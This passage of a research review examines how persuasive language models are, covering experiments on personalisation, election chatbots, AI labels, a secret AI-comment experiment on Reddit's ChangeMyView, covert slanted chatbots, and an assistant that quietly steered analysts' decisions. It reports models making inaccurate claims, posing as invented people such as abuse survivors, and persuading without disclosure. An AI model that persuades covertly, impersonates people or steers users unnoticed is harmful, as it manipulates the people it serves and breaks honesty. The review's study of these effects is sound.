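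Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how far a system combining the most effective model, training, instructions and personal data would move opinions. The average shift would be 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the typical condition they tested, and 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. The system would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in the typical condition. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

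The early conspiracy study had reported much better accuracy. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's checked claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, which was published before the data were corrected. Differences in the models and in their tasks may each explain part of the gap. GPT-4 Turbo was arguing against conspiracy theories, and there are usually many true arguments against them, while the models in the political studies had to defend whichever position they were given.

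### Does it help to know the listener?

Many people began to fear that campaigns could use personal data to find each voter's weak point after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica claimed to have done so in 2016. Language models make it easy to write a different message for every reader, but researchers disagree about how much more persuasive this makes the messages.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of personalising a model's arguments. They gave some models the listener's initial opinion and reasons. They trained others on conversations labelled with opinions, reasons and nine further facts, such as age and party. They also gave the reward model the same data, so that it could choose replies for a particular person. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points. No method added more than one point in any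 study.

This effect is real but small. If opinions follow a bell curve centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 25, a shift of 0.43 points moves about 7 people in 1,000 across the midpoint. That could matter in a close vote, but telling the model to use facts had an effect about five times as large.

Some researchers describe personalisation as much more important. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) refers to a consensus on its "decisive role". It cites Salvi and colleagues for an 81.2% increase in the odds of persuasion over a persuader without personal data. But that figure compares GPT-4 with a human opponent, and the corrected comparison of GPT-4 with and without personal data was inconclusive.

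The two studies may not conflict. If we assume the same standard deviation of 25, the interval in the correction by Salvi and colleagues converts very roughly to −0.4 to 11 points, which includes the 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found. The study by Salvi and colleagues is smaller and is compatible with a large benefit or almost none, while the larger study, which used different models and topics, gives a precise estimate near zero.

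Few other studies have tested personalisation directly. Hölbling and colleagues found only one in their review that did so explicitly. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes the wider research as mixed. In some experiments, messages written for the reader's personality or values did better than generic ones, while other large studies found that personal data added little to a good generic message.

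The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. According to Caffier and colleagues, several of the positive studies found that people perceived personalised messages as more persuasive. A reader can think a message suits her well without changing her opinion. *Sensed but Not Told* describes a similar gap in conversations about charity. Changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected how much people trusted it and how much empathy they felt, but did not consistently change how much they gave.

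Personalisation can also make a message less persuasive. In both experiments by Caffier and colleagues, donation appeals written for a different kind of reader did worse than generic ones. If a correct profile raised persuasion by one point and an incorrect one lowered it by three, a campaign with wrong data on a quarter of voters would gain nothing from personalising its messages.

In conversation, a model can also adapt without a profile, because people tell it what they think. Someone who says she fears for her local bakery has told the model something more useful than her age or her party. This may be why extra data added so little in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. It also means that their result doesn't count against the idea of answering each person's own reasons, as the model did in the conspiracy dialogues.

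### Voters in three countries

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested whether a model could also persuade voters in a national election, most of whom already favour a candidate. Before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025) explain in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the model was instructed to stay respectful, use facts and fit its arguments to the person's stated political preferences. Similar experiments took place around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and before a vote in Massachusetts on legalising psychedelic drugs.

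The commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* reports that more than 5,800 people took part in the experiments on the three national elections, plus 500 in Massachusetts. In each country, the researchers randomly chose which of the two leading candidates the model supported. Lin and colleagues report significant effects on candidate preference, larger than those usually found for video advertisements. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later, according to one summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a similar share remained for opinions on policy.

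The model had more success with people who initially opposed its candidate than with those who already supported the candidate, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*. Opponents had more room to change their views, so this doesn't necessarily mean they are easier to persuade. Factual arguments also worked better than talk about the candidates' personalities, which fits the results on information density.

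These findings differ from those of the campaign experiments that Kalla and Broockman reviewed, where the average effect on votes in general elections was zero. But those experiments measured candidate choice after ordinary campaign contact, while Lin and colleagues measured preferences and intentions after a conversation that participants had agreed to have. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and the same attempt might work differently in a real campaign.

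Lin and colleagues found that models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though they were instructed to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai attribute this to imbalances in what the models have learned. A model that has learned fewer accurate arguments for one candidate may fill the gap with inaccurate ones. The comparison covers only what the models wrote, not how truthful the candidates or their campaigns were. Still, two campaigns could give a model the same instructions to be truthful and mislead voters to different degrees.

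### Telling people that the writer is an AI

Some lawmakers want companies to label text written by AI, partly so that people will read it more critically. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested such labels with 1,601 Americans. Each read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers randomly told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved support by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to that effect. This held across political parties, ages, education levels and amounts of experience with AI.

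The lack of a significant difference doesn't rule out a small one. With about 530 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error for comparing two labels would be about 3 points either way. The label is very unlikely to have removed most of the effect, but it could have reduced it by a point or two without producing a significant difference. The wording may also matter, since "expert AI model" sounds more authoritative than a plain notice that a text is AI-generated.

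Other results on AI labels are mixed. The review *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) cites a study in which labelling arguments as AI-generated could make them less persuasive, though they still had an effect. Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* describes a follow-up to the conspiracy experiments in which the chatbot reduced belief whether the researchers called it an AI or a human. These experiments give little reason to expect labels to protect people from persuasion, though people may have other reasons for wanting to know who wrote a text.

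### Comparison with human debaters

Evidence and length help models persuade, as they seem to help people. On ChangeMyView, winning replies were longer and contained more links, but it was unclear whether that was why they won. Hackenburg and colleagues, however, could randomly vary the instructions they gave the same model. Its knowledge stayed constant, and it was more persuasive when told to present facts.

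Reputation may matter less for models than for people. Showing a high delta total seemed to help experienced challengers on ChangeMyView, while presenting the author as an AI or as a human expert made no detectable difference in the labelling experiment. These results are only loosely comparable, because the labels identified the kind of author but not the author's record. Researchers could compare them more closely by telling some readers how often a particular model had changed people's minds or been wrong. This might matter, since people in the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues followed Claude less as the quiz went on.

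A person can also persuade by belonging to the same group as the listener. The volunteers who wrote donation appeals drew on what they had in common with their readers, and canvassers could tell voters about their own experience of being judged. The models persuaded without any of this, so a shared identity isn't necessary, though it may still help. A model can use one only by claiming a background it doesn't have, which is manipulation even if everything else it writes is true.

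## The undisclosed AI experiment on ChangeMyView

People who join a persuasion experiment know they are being studied, even if they don't know whether they are talking to a person or a model. Researchers at the University of Zurich wanted to know how well models persuade people who are unaware of the study. From November 2024 to March 2025, they posted AI-written comments on ChangeMyView from accounts that appeared to belong to people, without telling the posters, the moderators or Reddit. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that the researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators told the forum's users on 26 April, in a statement titled *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025).

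### What the researchers did

The team started with 34 accounts, as Ho (2025) reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. Within two weeks Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of them, hiding their posts from other users. The other 13 kept posting, at 10 to 15 comments a day. The moderators put the total at about 1,700 comments, while the archive that Jaidka and Ahmed analysed holds 1,532. The researchers' draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), covers comments on only 1,061 posts, possibly because it leaves out the shadow-banned accounts.

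A program first discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, which the models might lack. It then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the "community aligned" condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained further on comments that had won deltas.

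For each post, the models wrote 16 replies. A model judge compared them in pairs, eliminating one from each pair until one reply remained. A researcher checked that reply for harmful content, and it usually appeared about 15 minutes after the post. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly used a reward model to choose among drafts, but they had trained it on measured changes of opinion.

Many comments included invented life stories. One account posted as a man who had been a victim of statutory rape at 15, and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. A third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The draft paper does not mention these identities. Jaidka and Ahmed found first-person identity claims in 43% of the archived comments, counting claims about professions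 and experiences as well as race or gender.

They also report that 46% of comments "targeted" an identity, but this overstates how often the comments singled out the poster. The language model that labelled the comments counted one about relations between the United States and Europe because it mentioned Americans and Europeans.

### The claimed results

The draft is a short summary that has not been through peer review. It reports the share of comments that earned a delta.

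| Condition | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Community aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human commenters | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

By these figures, the AI comments succeeded three to six times as often as human comments. The researchers concluded that language models surpass "all previously known benchmarks of human persuasiveness".

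Profiling the posters made no detectable difference. Personalised and generic comments differed by 1.2 points, but with about 160 comments in each condition, the margin of error for that gap is roughly 8 points either way. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) singled out the success of the personalised arguments, although the generic ones did almost as well.

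Training on winning comments seems to have made the replies less persuasive, if anything. But these community-aligned replies all came from GPT-4o, while the other conditions also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, so the training may not explain the difference. Hackenburg and colleagues also found no gain in persuasiveness from training a model to imitate persuasive conversations.

### Were the comments really that persuasive?

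The AI comments' lead over human commenters was much larger than in experiments where people had agreed to take part. The generic comments' odds of success were about seven times those of human comments. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Salvi and colleagues, the models' odds of success were less than twice a person's.

Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of human baseline, which includes every direct reply to a post. The draft treats all of these as real attempts at persuasion because the forum's rules require them to challenge the view. But the rules also allow clarifying questions, and many people write only a quick objection. The typical AI comment had 226 words, whereas half the comments in the collection by Tan and colleagues have 59 or fewer. Longer replies win more deltas, so the comparison is partly between carefully selected short essays and quick replies.

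The draft also compares the models with individual users, including experts, who had made at least 30 comments in the previous year and already had at least 30 deltas. The generic condition had a higher success rate than about 96% of these experts. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with all commenters, though experts also sometimes post short replies.

Speed may have helped too, since early replies on the forum do better. The researchers say their results hold after they control for the time between post and comment, but they give no figures.

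Deleted posts leave a larger gap in the evidence. The team dropped every post that its writer or someone else later removed, which left 478 of 1,061. If people whose minds had not changed were more likely to delete their posts, the success rates are too high. If the groups were the same size, about 70 of the 478 comments earned a delta. In the worst case, where none of the comments on the other 583 posts did, the overall rate would be 70/1,061, or 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate. The team doesn't say in the draft whether it also removed deleted posts from the human baseline.

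The researchers did not tell posters in any condition that a comment came from an AI, so the experiment can't show whether posters would have given deltas to comments they knew were AI-written. In the labelling experiment, saying that an AI had written a policy message made no significant difference to its persuasiveness, but those messages did not rely on anyone's life story. Someone who awards a delta because a rape survivor agrees with part of their view, and explains why from experience, would have much less reason to do so if they knew that no such person existed. It is unclear how much the invented identities contributed to the results, because nobody has tested whether comments that used them won more deltas, and the archive doesn't show which condition each comment belonged to.

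Some of the other users may also have been bots. Forum members asked how the researchers could know that the posters were people. If a bot wrote a post and awarded the delta, that delta would not show that a person had changed their mind.

The Atlantic notes that the human baseline assumes nobody else was using AI. If some commenters were using it without disclosing it, the draft would understate the models' lead over people. For example, if models wrote 10% of the baseline replies and succeeded 17% of the time, people would have succeeded only about 1.1% of the time, since 0.1 × 17 + 0.9 × 1.1 gives the baseline's overall success rate of about 2.7%.

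No user ever raised the suspicion that the comments were AI-written, and the researchers took this as a sign of how well AI blends in. This is weak evidence, because the forum's Rule 3 restricts accusations against other users. The moderators had to explain in their statement that the rule did not stop people from discussing the fake accounts. Reddit had also caught and hidden 21 of the 34 accounts early on, though AI-written text may not have been among its reasons.

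### The case for secrecy

The researchers argued that an experiment that asks for consent can't measure what a propagandist could achieve, because people behave differently when they know someone may be trying to persuade them, and a propagandist would give no warning. They said the risks were low because posters on ChangeMyView have asked for counterarguments, a person reviewed every comment, and 10 to 15 comments a day were negligible on a forum that receives about 7,000. In a reply to the moderators, quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, they added that malicious actors could already use the same models to manipulate elections. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but defended the decision.

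The moderators replied that people don't visit the forum to be experimented on, and that they would have refused permission. They objected to the invented identities and to a program that searched users' histories for personal details. They also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts without deceiving anyone. That comparison isn't entirely fair to the Zurich team, because OpenAI's test didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

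With participants' consent, researchers can still hide a conversation partner's identity or even expose people to falsehoods. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues obtained informed consent from everyone but did not say whether the partner was a person or an AI. Costello and colleagues warned participants that some information might be inaccurate, and corrected any false claims about conspiracies before people left. But people who consent know they are in an experiment, and the Zurich researchers were right that something is lost when participants know this.

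Secrecy alone doesn't explain the moderators' anger, because they had let Manzoor and colleagues hide thousands of users' delta totals without asking those users. In *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025), one moderator said the moderators gladly give researchers data and help, especially when researchers ask first. The Zurich researchers had not asked, and they had manipulated members instead of only observing them.

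In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst sets out when researchers may do without individual consent. The study should carry only the risks of everyday life, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the knowledge gained should be valuable enough to justify it. Researchers must then tell participants about the study as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst adds that a study inside a community also needs permission from whoever protects that community, just as a study in a school needs the school's permission.

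By these standards, the lack of permission is the clearest failure. Hurst would have required the moderators' authorisation, and thinks the study would probably not have qualified as low-risk because an AI posed as a trauma therapist. She admits that she might not have foreseen the impersonation when reviewing the proposal. The researchers had less excuse for missing the problem, since they read each comment before it was posted.

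The researchers also falsely told the profiling model in its instructions that the users had given informed consent and donated their data, so it did not need to worry about ethics or privacy. 404 Media published the instructions in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

### The university, Reddit and the paper

The researchers said that an ethics committee had approved their work, but the committee's opinion was more guarded. It reviewed the experiment in April 2024 as one of four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). It called the study exceptionally challenging and gave the team non-binding advice to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The moderators say that the team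 later switched from arguments based on values to personalised and fine-tuned ones without consulting the committee again.

After the moderators complained, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It told the moderators that it could not block publication, and that suppressing the paper would be disproportionate because the insights were important and the risks minimal. Once the affair became public, the researchers decided not to publish. Their names remain undisclosed, and one of them told a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats.

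Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. Reddit later said it had improved its automated detection, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

Withholding the paper deters others from running similar experiments, which was the moderators' main reason for requesting it. It also prevents outsiders from checking the success rates. Copies of the draft still circulate, so people continue to cite its most striking number without the methods and data that a full paper would have to include.

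### Research on forums after Zurich

ChangeMyView already banned undisclosed AI before the experiment, so the affair mainly showed how hard such a ban is to enforce against people who don't respect it. Jaidka and Ahmed therefore want independent audits of how AI systems make themselves seem credible, in addition to disclosure. They found references to outside sources in 75% of the archived comments and claims based on experience in 65%, and suggest that this combination distinguishes the AI accounts from people. But they compare the comments with earlier studies of human arguments, not with human replies to the same posts. Another supposed marker is that 93% of the comments disagreed with the poster, but a high rate is to be expected because the rules require disagreement.

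The university's ethics committee said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments. Jaidka and Ahmed recommend the same, along with a ban on impersonating identities in debate forums. They argue that individual consent doesn't cover harm to a community, such as a loss of trust among people who never received an AI comment.

Standards are less settled for researchers who only read public posts. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 analysis which found that only 13.9% of studies using Reddit data mentioned an ethics board or something similar. It also describes researchers who had ethical approval for their paper but retracted it after the community they had studied complained.

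Many researchers feared that they would suffer for the Zurich team's conduct. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research warned in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) that companies have used earlier scandals to justify restricting access to data, while experimenting on their own users. It called on regulators to make companies disclose such experiments as well.

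The experiment hardly affected the forum's record of deltas. If about 1% of 7,000 daily comments earn one, users awarded some 8,000 over the four months, and the AI comments in the draft earned about 70 of them. Researchers can also remove those comments because the accounts are known, but they have no list of the other accounts that post AI-written text.

Undisclosed AI comments matter most for studies of recent debates. The discussions that Tan and colleagues collected ended in 2015, long before chatbots could write a convincing reply. In newer discussions, a long comment full of sources no longer shows that its writer knew the subject or made an effort, and an account with many deltas may be run by a program. A delta from a real person still records that something changed their view, but not necessarily that another person did. Researchers who compare models with "human" commenters will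 need debates from before such models were available, or some way to verify who wrote the replies.

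## AI influence in everyday use and in elections

The Zurich researchers hid their experiment, but the people they wrote to had asked for an argument. Most people who open a chatbot want help with an email, a recipe or some code. A model can influence their politics only if politics comes up, and a campaign's chatbot can influence only the voters who answer it. Experiments in which people agree to a persuasive conversation don't test whether that conversation would happen in everyday use or in a campaign.

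### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 people. One randomly chosen group used a custom-built chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used the same chatbot without the hidden instructions. A third group also used the chatbot without those instructions, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

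Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. If the standard deviation were 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100, they would be about 0.9 and 9 points. The open conversation had roughly the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found in their survey experiments, so the chatbot could evidently argue persuasively when it did so openly.

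The covert effect may well be zero. If the three groups were equal in size and nobody dropped out, each had about 1,053 people, and a simple comparison of two groups has a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations. The true effect could then be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.12. Adjusting for people's starting opinions would narrow this range, to about −0.02 to 0.09 if those opinions had a correlation of 0.8 with the final ones. These are rough calculations, but even an effect of 0.12 would be only a third of the effect of the open conversation.

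Timing could explain part of that difference. The open conversation took place after the weeks of ordinary use, while some of the covert arguments may have been weeks old by the time people gave their final opinions. If the open conversation's effect faded as quickly as the effects of the GPT-4o conversations in the British experiments, it would fall to between 0.13 and 0.15 standard deviations after a month, still about four times the covert effect.

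The covert result is also an average over everyone who had the slanted chatbot, including people who never mentioned the policy. If only one person in ten raised it, and the chatbot influenced only those people, it moved them by about 0.34 standard deviations, almost as much as the open conversation did. If everyone raised it, covert argument hardly works. A company trying to shift public opinion would get the same small result either way, but the risk to someone who asks a chatbot about politics every day would be much greater in the first case.

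Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. The experiment supports this for one economic policy, but persuasion could be stronger or weaker on other subjects. People ask chatbots about their health or their work more often than about most economic policies, which would give a slanted model more opportunities to influence them. But many people hold firmer views on abortion or immigration than on economic policy, and may be harder to persuade. The experiment lasted eight weeks, which is much longer than a survey experiment but short compared with the years people may use the same assistant.

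### Assistants that take a side

A slanted assistant has more influence when its slant concerns the task at hand, such as shopping, because the subject is then certain to come up. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) measured how often people chose sponsored products after a chatbot had promoted them. About 61% did when there were no restrictions on how the chatbot promoted them. The figure was 55.5% when the products were labelled as sponsored and people were warned in advance, a difference that chance could explain. It fell to 40.7% when the chatbot was told to conceal that it was trying to persuade.

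Some people would have chosen a sponsored product anyway, so these percentages aren't effect sizes. But they suggest that hiding the attempt makes persuasion less effective, as it may have in Kalla's experiment. A chatbot that has to look neutral can't argue as forcefully. Participants who had used a persuasive chatbot valued the products they chose at least as much as participants who had chosen freely, so dissatisfaction would not have alerted them to its influence.

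A writing assistant can influence people's views without presenting an argument. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the team had set up to favour one side. Its slant appeared both in their posts, which 500 independent judges assessed, and in the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

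The writers' survey answers may have shifted because the assistant's suggestions contained arguments that were new to them, or because they wanted their answers to match what they had just written. If it was mainly the second, the shift may not last long. *Reactive Writers* (2026) examines how an assistant that completes people's sentences changes the way they find ideas and compose a text, again on the subject of social media. A suggestion can arrive before the writer has decided what to say, and may replace an idea she would otherwise have had. The paper also points out that any assistant has to choose some framing or example, even if its makers try to keep it out of politics.

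The largest effects come from an experiment with professionals. Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic recruited 61 analysts with experience in causal inference, which uses data to work out what causes what. The analysts had to advise whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand an advisory programme, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. Fifty of them worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and 11 chose to work without it.

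Each analyst had to make four decisions about method, each with two reasonable options. One was whether to measure productivity as harvest per hectare or per unit of cost, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*. A virtual coin toss determined which option the assistant would argue for, and nobody told the analysts about this. The assistant had instructions to represent the data honestly and give way if the evidence went against its option.

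Analysts chose the option the assistant supported 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Since a coin toss decided which option the assistant supported, its support raised the share of analysts who chose an option by about 72 percentage points on average. The share who followed the assistant ranged from 81% on the scope of the evaluation to 92% on the measure of productivity, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*.

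When the analysts explained their decisions, 77% used at least one of the assistant's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% said where the arguments came from. Just over half of those who answered a final questionnaire thought the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the assistant's. According to Obozrevatel, the assistant had influenced them about as much as it did those who thought its judgement had mattered more.

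The assistant's slant mattered less for the final recommendation. When it favoured expansion, 54% of analysts recommended expanding the programme, compared with 36% when it didn't. With about 25 people in each group, this gap could easily be due to chance. By then the analysts had a numerical result and a threshold to compare it with, so there was less to argue about. The earlier decisions could still have changed that result, though.

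These results don't show that the analysts were careless. Both options were reasonable, so accepting a well-argued suggestion had little downside, and checking every alternative would have taken time. Only three of the 50 who used the assistant made a serious error of method, compared with six of the 11 who worked without it, though the second group had less experience. The researchers had strengthened the assistant's preferences to make their effect measurable, so an ordinary assistant would probably influence analysts less.

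In all these experiments, the assistant favoured a particular option. When an assistant doesn't favour one, its help may have no average effect on people's decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with a ChatGPT model and some with another person, while a control group decided alone. People preferred the model's advice to a person's, but neither changed the average amount they gave. With about 143 people in each group, the experiment could have missed an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Advice could also have led some people to give more and others less, leaving the average unchanged.

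### People without a settled view

Kalla's chatbot argued against a view that each participant already held, while many of the analysts probably had no opinion on how to weight farm data until they had to choose.

New information should change a person's opinion more when she has heard little about the subject. Suppose her opinion is the average of everything she has heard about it, with each item scored from 0 to 100. If she has heard four items averaging 50 and then hears an argument scored 90, her opinion rises to 58. If she has heard 39 items averaging 50, the same argument raises it only to 51. Someone new to a subject also has fewer counterarguments ready and may not know which side her party takes.

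The analyst study offers some evidence for this. Among analysts who had stated a preference before hearing the assistant's case, 60% switched when the assistant disagreed with them and 6% switched when it agreed. If it agreed with half of these analysts, about 77% ended up agreeing with it ((60% + 94%) ÷ 2). The figure for all analysts was 86%, so those who had not stated a preference must have followed the assistant more than 86% of the time. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, such as how well they knew the methods.

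People who already hold an opinion can still be persuaded. The conversations about conspiracy theories weakened even deeply held beliefs, but there the model could spend several minutes answering the person's reasons. An assistant that slips an argument into help with something else has less opportunity to do this, which may be why its influence depends more on people being undecided.

Professional decisions of this kind also add up differently from votes. Some of the choices made by 50 analysts with different habits will cancel out, but if all 50 use the same model, its preferences could push all their analyses in one direction without anyone choosing it. *The Insider* quotes the researchers' warning that such preferences could affect policy and research.

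### What chatbots tell voters

Estimates of how many American adults have used AI for election information range from 8% to 40%, depending on the survey question. Researchers at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, who cite these figures on the CITP Blog, tested whether ChatGPT gives different answers to different voters. They recruited 160 users in five states with close Senate races and ran the test from 31 October to 3 November 2026, just before the midterm elections for Congress.

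Participants installed a browser extension that sent political questions through their own ChatGPT accounts. It asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. The repeats showed how much ChatGPT's answers varied when the setting stayed the same. Two language models from different companies then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), without being told whether memory was on.

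With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant shift. Answers were at least one point closer to the user's party in 19% of comparisons and at least one point further away in 14%. Memory had the largest effect on questions about local election news, such as what happened at a particular rally. When asked for voting advice, ChatGPT almost never told people how to vote. The judges found a recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers.

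Model judges can be unreliable about small differences, but the study also measured which candidate each answer named first, which didn't require a model judge. For Democratic users, switching memory on reduced the share of answers that named the Republican candidate first from 56% to 48%. For Republican users, the change was small and could be due to chance.

The audit measures what ChatGPT wrote, but nobody tested whether the answers changed anyone's opinion. A difference of a tenth of a standard deviation in the slant of answers would probably shift attitudes by much less than that. If memory does influence people, it may strengthen the views of voters in both parties. Those shifts could largely cancel out in an election result while leaving voters further apart.

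The team repeated the audit about a week after the election with 167 users, changing questions such as "Who should I vote for?" to the past tense. CITP Blog's *ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports that ChatGPT now named a candidate as the better match in 34 of 616 answers (5.5%), usually a Democrat. Before the vote, 78% of answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, the official source of voting information that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, but none did afterwards. OpenAI may have relaxed its precautions after the election, or ChatGPT may treat questions about a past vote as less sensitive. Both sets of results are preliminary.

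Many people also read AI summaries without asking a chatbot anything. According to the Princeton team, 65% of Americans see them in search results at least sometimes. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) compared news articles with AI browsers' summaries of them and found that the summaries tended to be less politically biased, especially for international news.

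When the summary of a neutral article was partisan, it usually leaned the same way as the outlet. Among neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9% got a right-leaning summary and 1% a left-leaning one. For left-leaning outlets, 6% got a left-leaning summary and almost none a right-leaning one. The articles may have differed in ways the ratings missed, so the summariser may not have been reacting to the outlet's name. This study, too, measured texts rather than readers' opinions.

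### The 2026 midterms

Some campaigns used chatbots to persuade voters by text message. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*) that it had trained a model to behave like a deep canvasser. It had sent over 3 million texts, which led to more than 35,000 conversations. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people (1.7%) exchanged messages with his chatbot.

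Tadepalli takes the low response as evidence that the method didn't work, and adds that only 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed for an hour or more. The 10% to 20% figure comes from Vector and the 1.7% from Parsi's campaign, so they don't describe the same voters. An hour-long conversation is also unusual for any kind of campaign contact, although people who are texting may spend most of the hour doing something else.

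Parsi's campaign used the chatbot both to persuade voters and to learn their views. The campaign received transcripts of the conversations and a score for how closely each voter agreed with him. He then telephoned many who disagreed, so any votes he gained this way would be partly due to his calls. The chatbot told people at the start that it was an AI, but most states don't require campaigns to disclose this.

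CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted close to 300 advertisements made with AI. Campaigns spent over $187 million promoting them, up from about $50,000 in 2024. Republicans sponsored most of these advertisements, and the Democrats won the election easily. The Democratic candidate James Talarico won after one video showed him defacing a Bible, and Abdul El-Sayed won after another showed him laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11".

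Their victories don't show that the advertisements had no effect, because the two might have won by more without them. Tadepalli offers a better test. If AI messages had caused a late swing, the Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is evidence against a large late effect, but a polling error of that size would easily hide a small one, and the last polls would already have picked up an earlier one. The advertisements were also static messages, so their failure would be weak evidence about whether conversations persuade.

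Foreign operations had trouble finding readers. The research firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew attention mostly from within their own circles. The Russian operation Doppelgänger produced more than 150,000 posts on X and used over 1,000 automated accounts to amplify them. A campaign linked to Iran published about 100 articles under invented names. Neither of these two campaigns dealt only with the midterms, and most of the Iran-linked articles were about relations with the United States.

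Investigators caught these operations, but quieter or more successful ones may have escaped them. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told CNA that some attempts may come to light much later, and that targets have reason to keep quiet. Another researcher there, Saifuddin Ahmed, thinks small operations usually fail to reach an audience unless an influencer or politician shares their content. Election results wouldn't reveal a loss of trust, which worries him more because the existence of fakes lets people dismiss real evidence as invented.

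### The arithmetic of reach

Vector's figures can be used to estimate roughly how many votes a texting campaign might gain. About 1.2% of its texts led to a conversation (35,000 of 3,000,000). If it texted some voters more than once, the share of voters who talked was higher.

No one has measured how many of those conversations changed a vote, so this estimate uses an assumed rate. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, about one American participant in 25 changed their stated voting intention, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). At that 4% rate, Vector's 35,000 conversations would have changed the intentions of 1,400 voters, or about one for every 2,100 texts. If only a third of those changes lasted until the election, the number would be about 470.

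The 4% could be too high, because it measures volunteers' intentions, not their votes, and many people who answer a campaign's text may already support the candidate. It could also be too low, because the experimental conversations typically took about six minutes and some of Vector's lasted much longer.

The cost of gaining one voter is

$$\text{cost per persuaded voter} = \frac{c}{r \times e}$$

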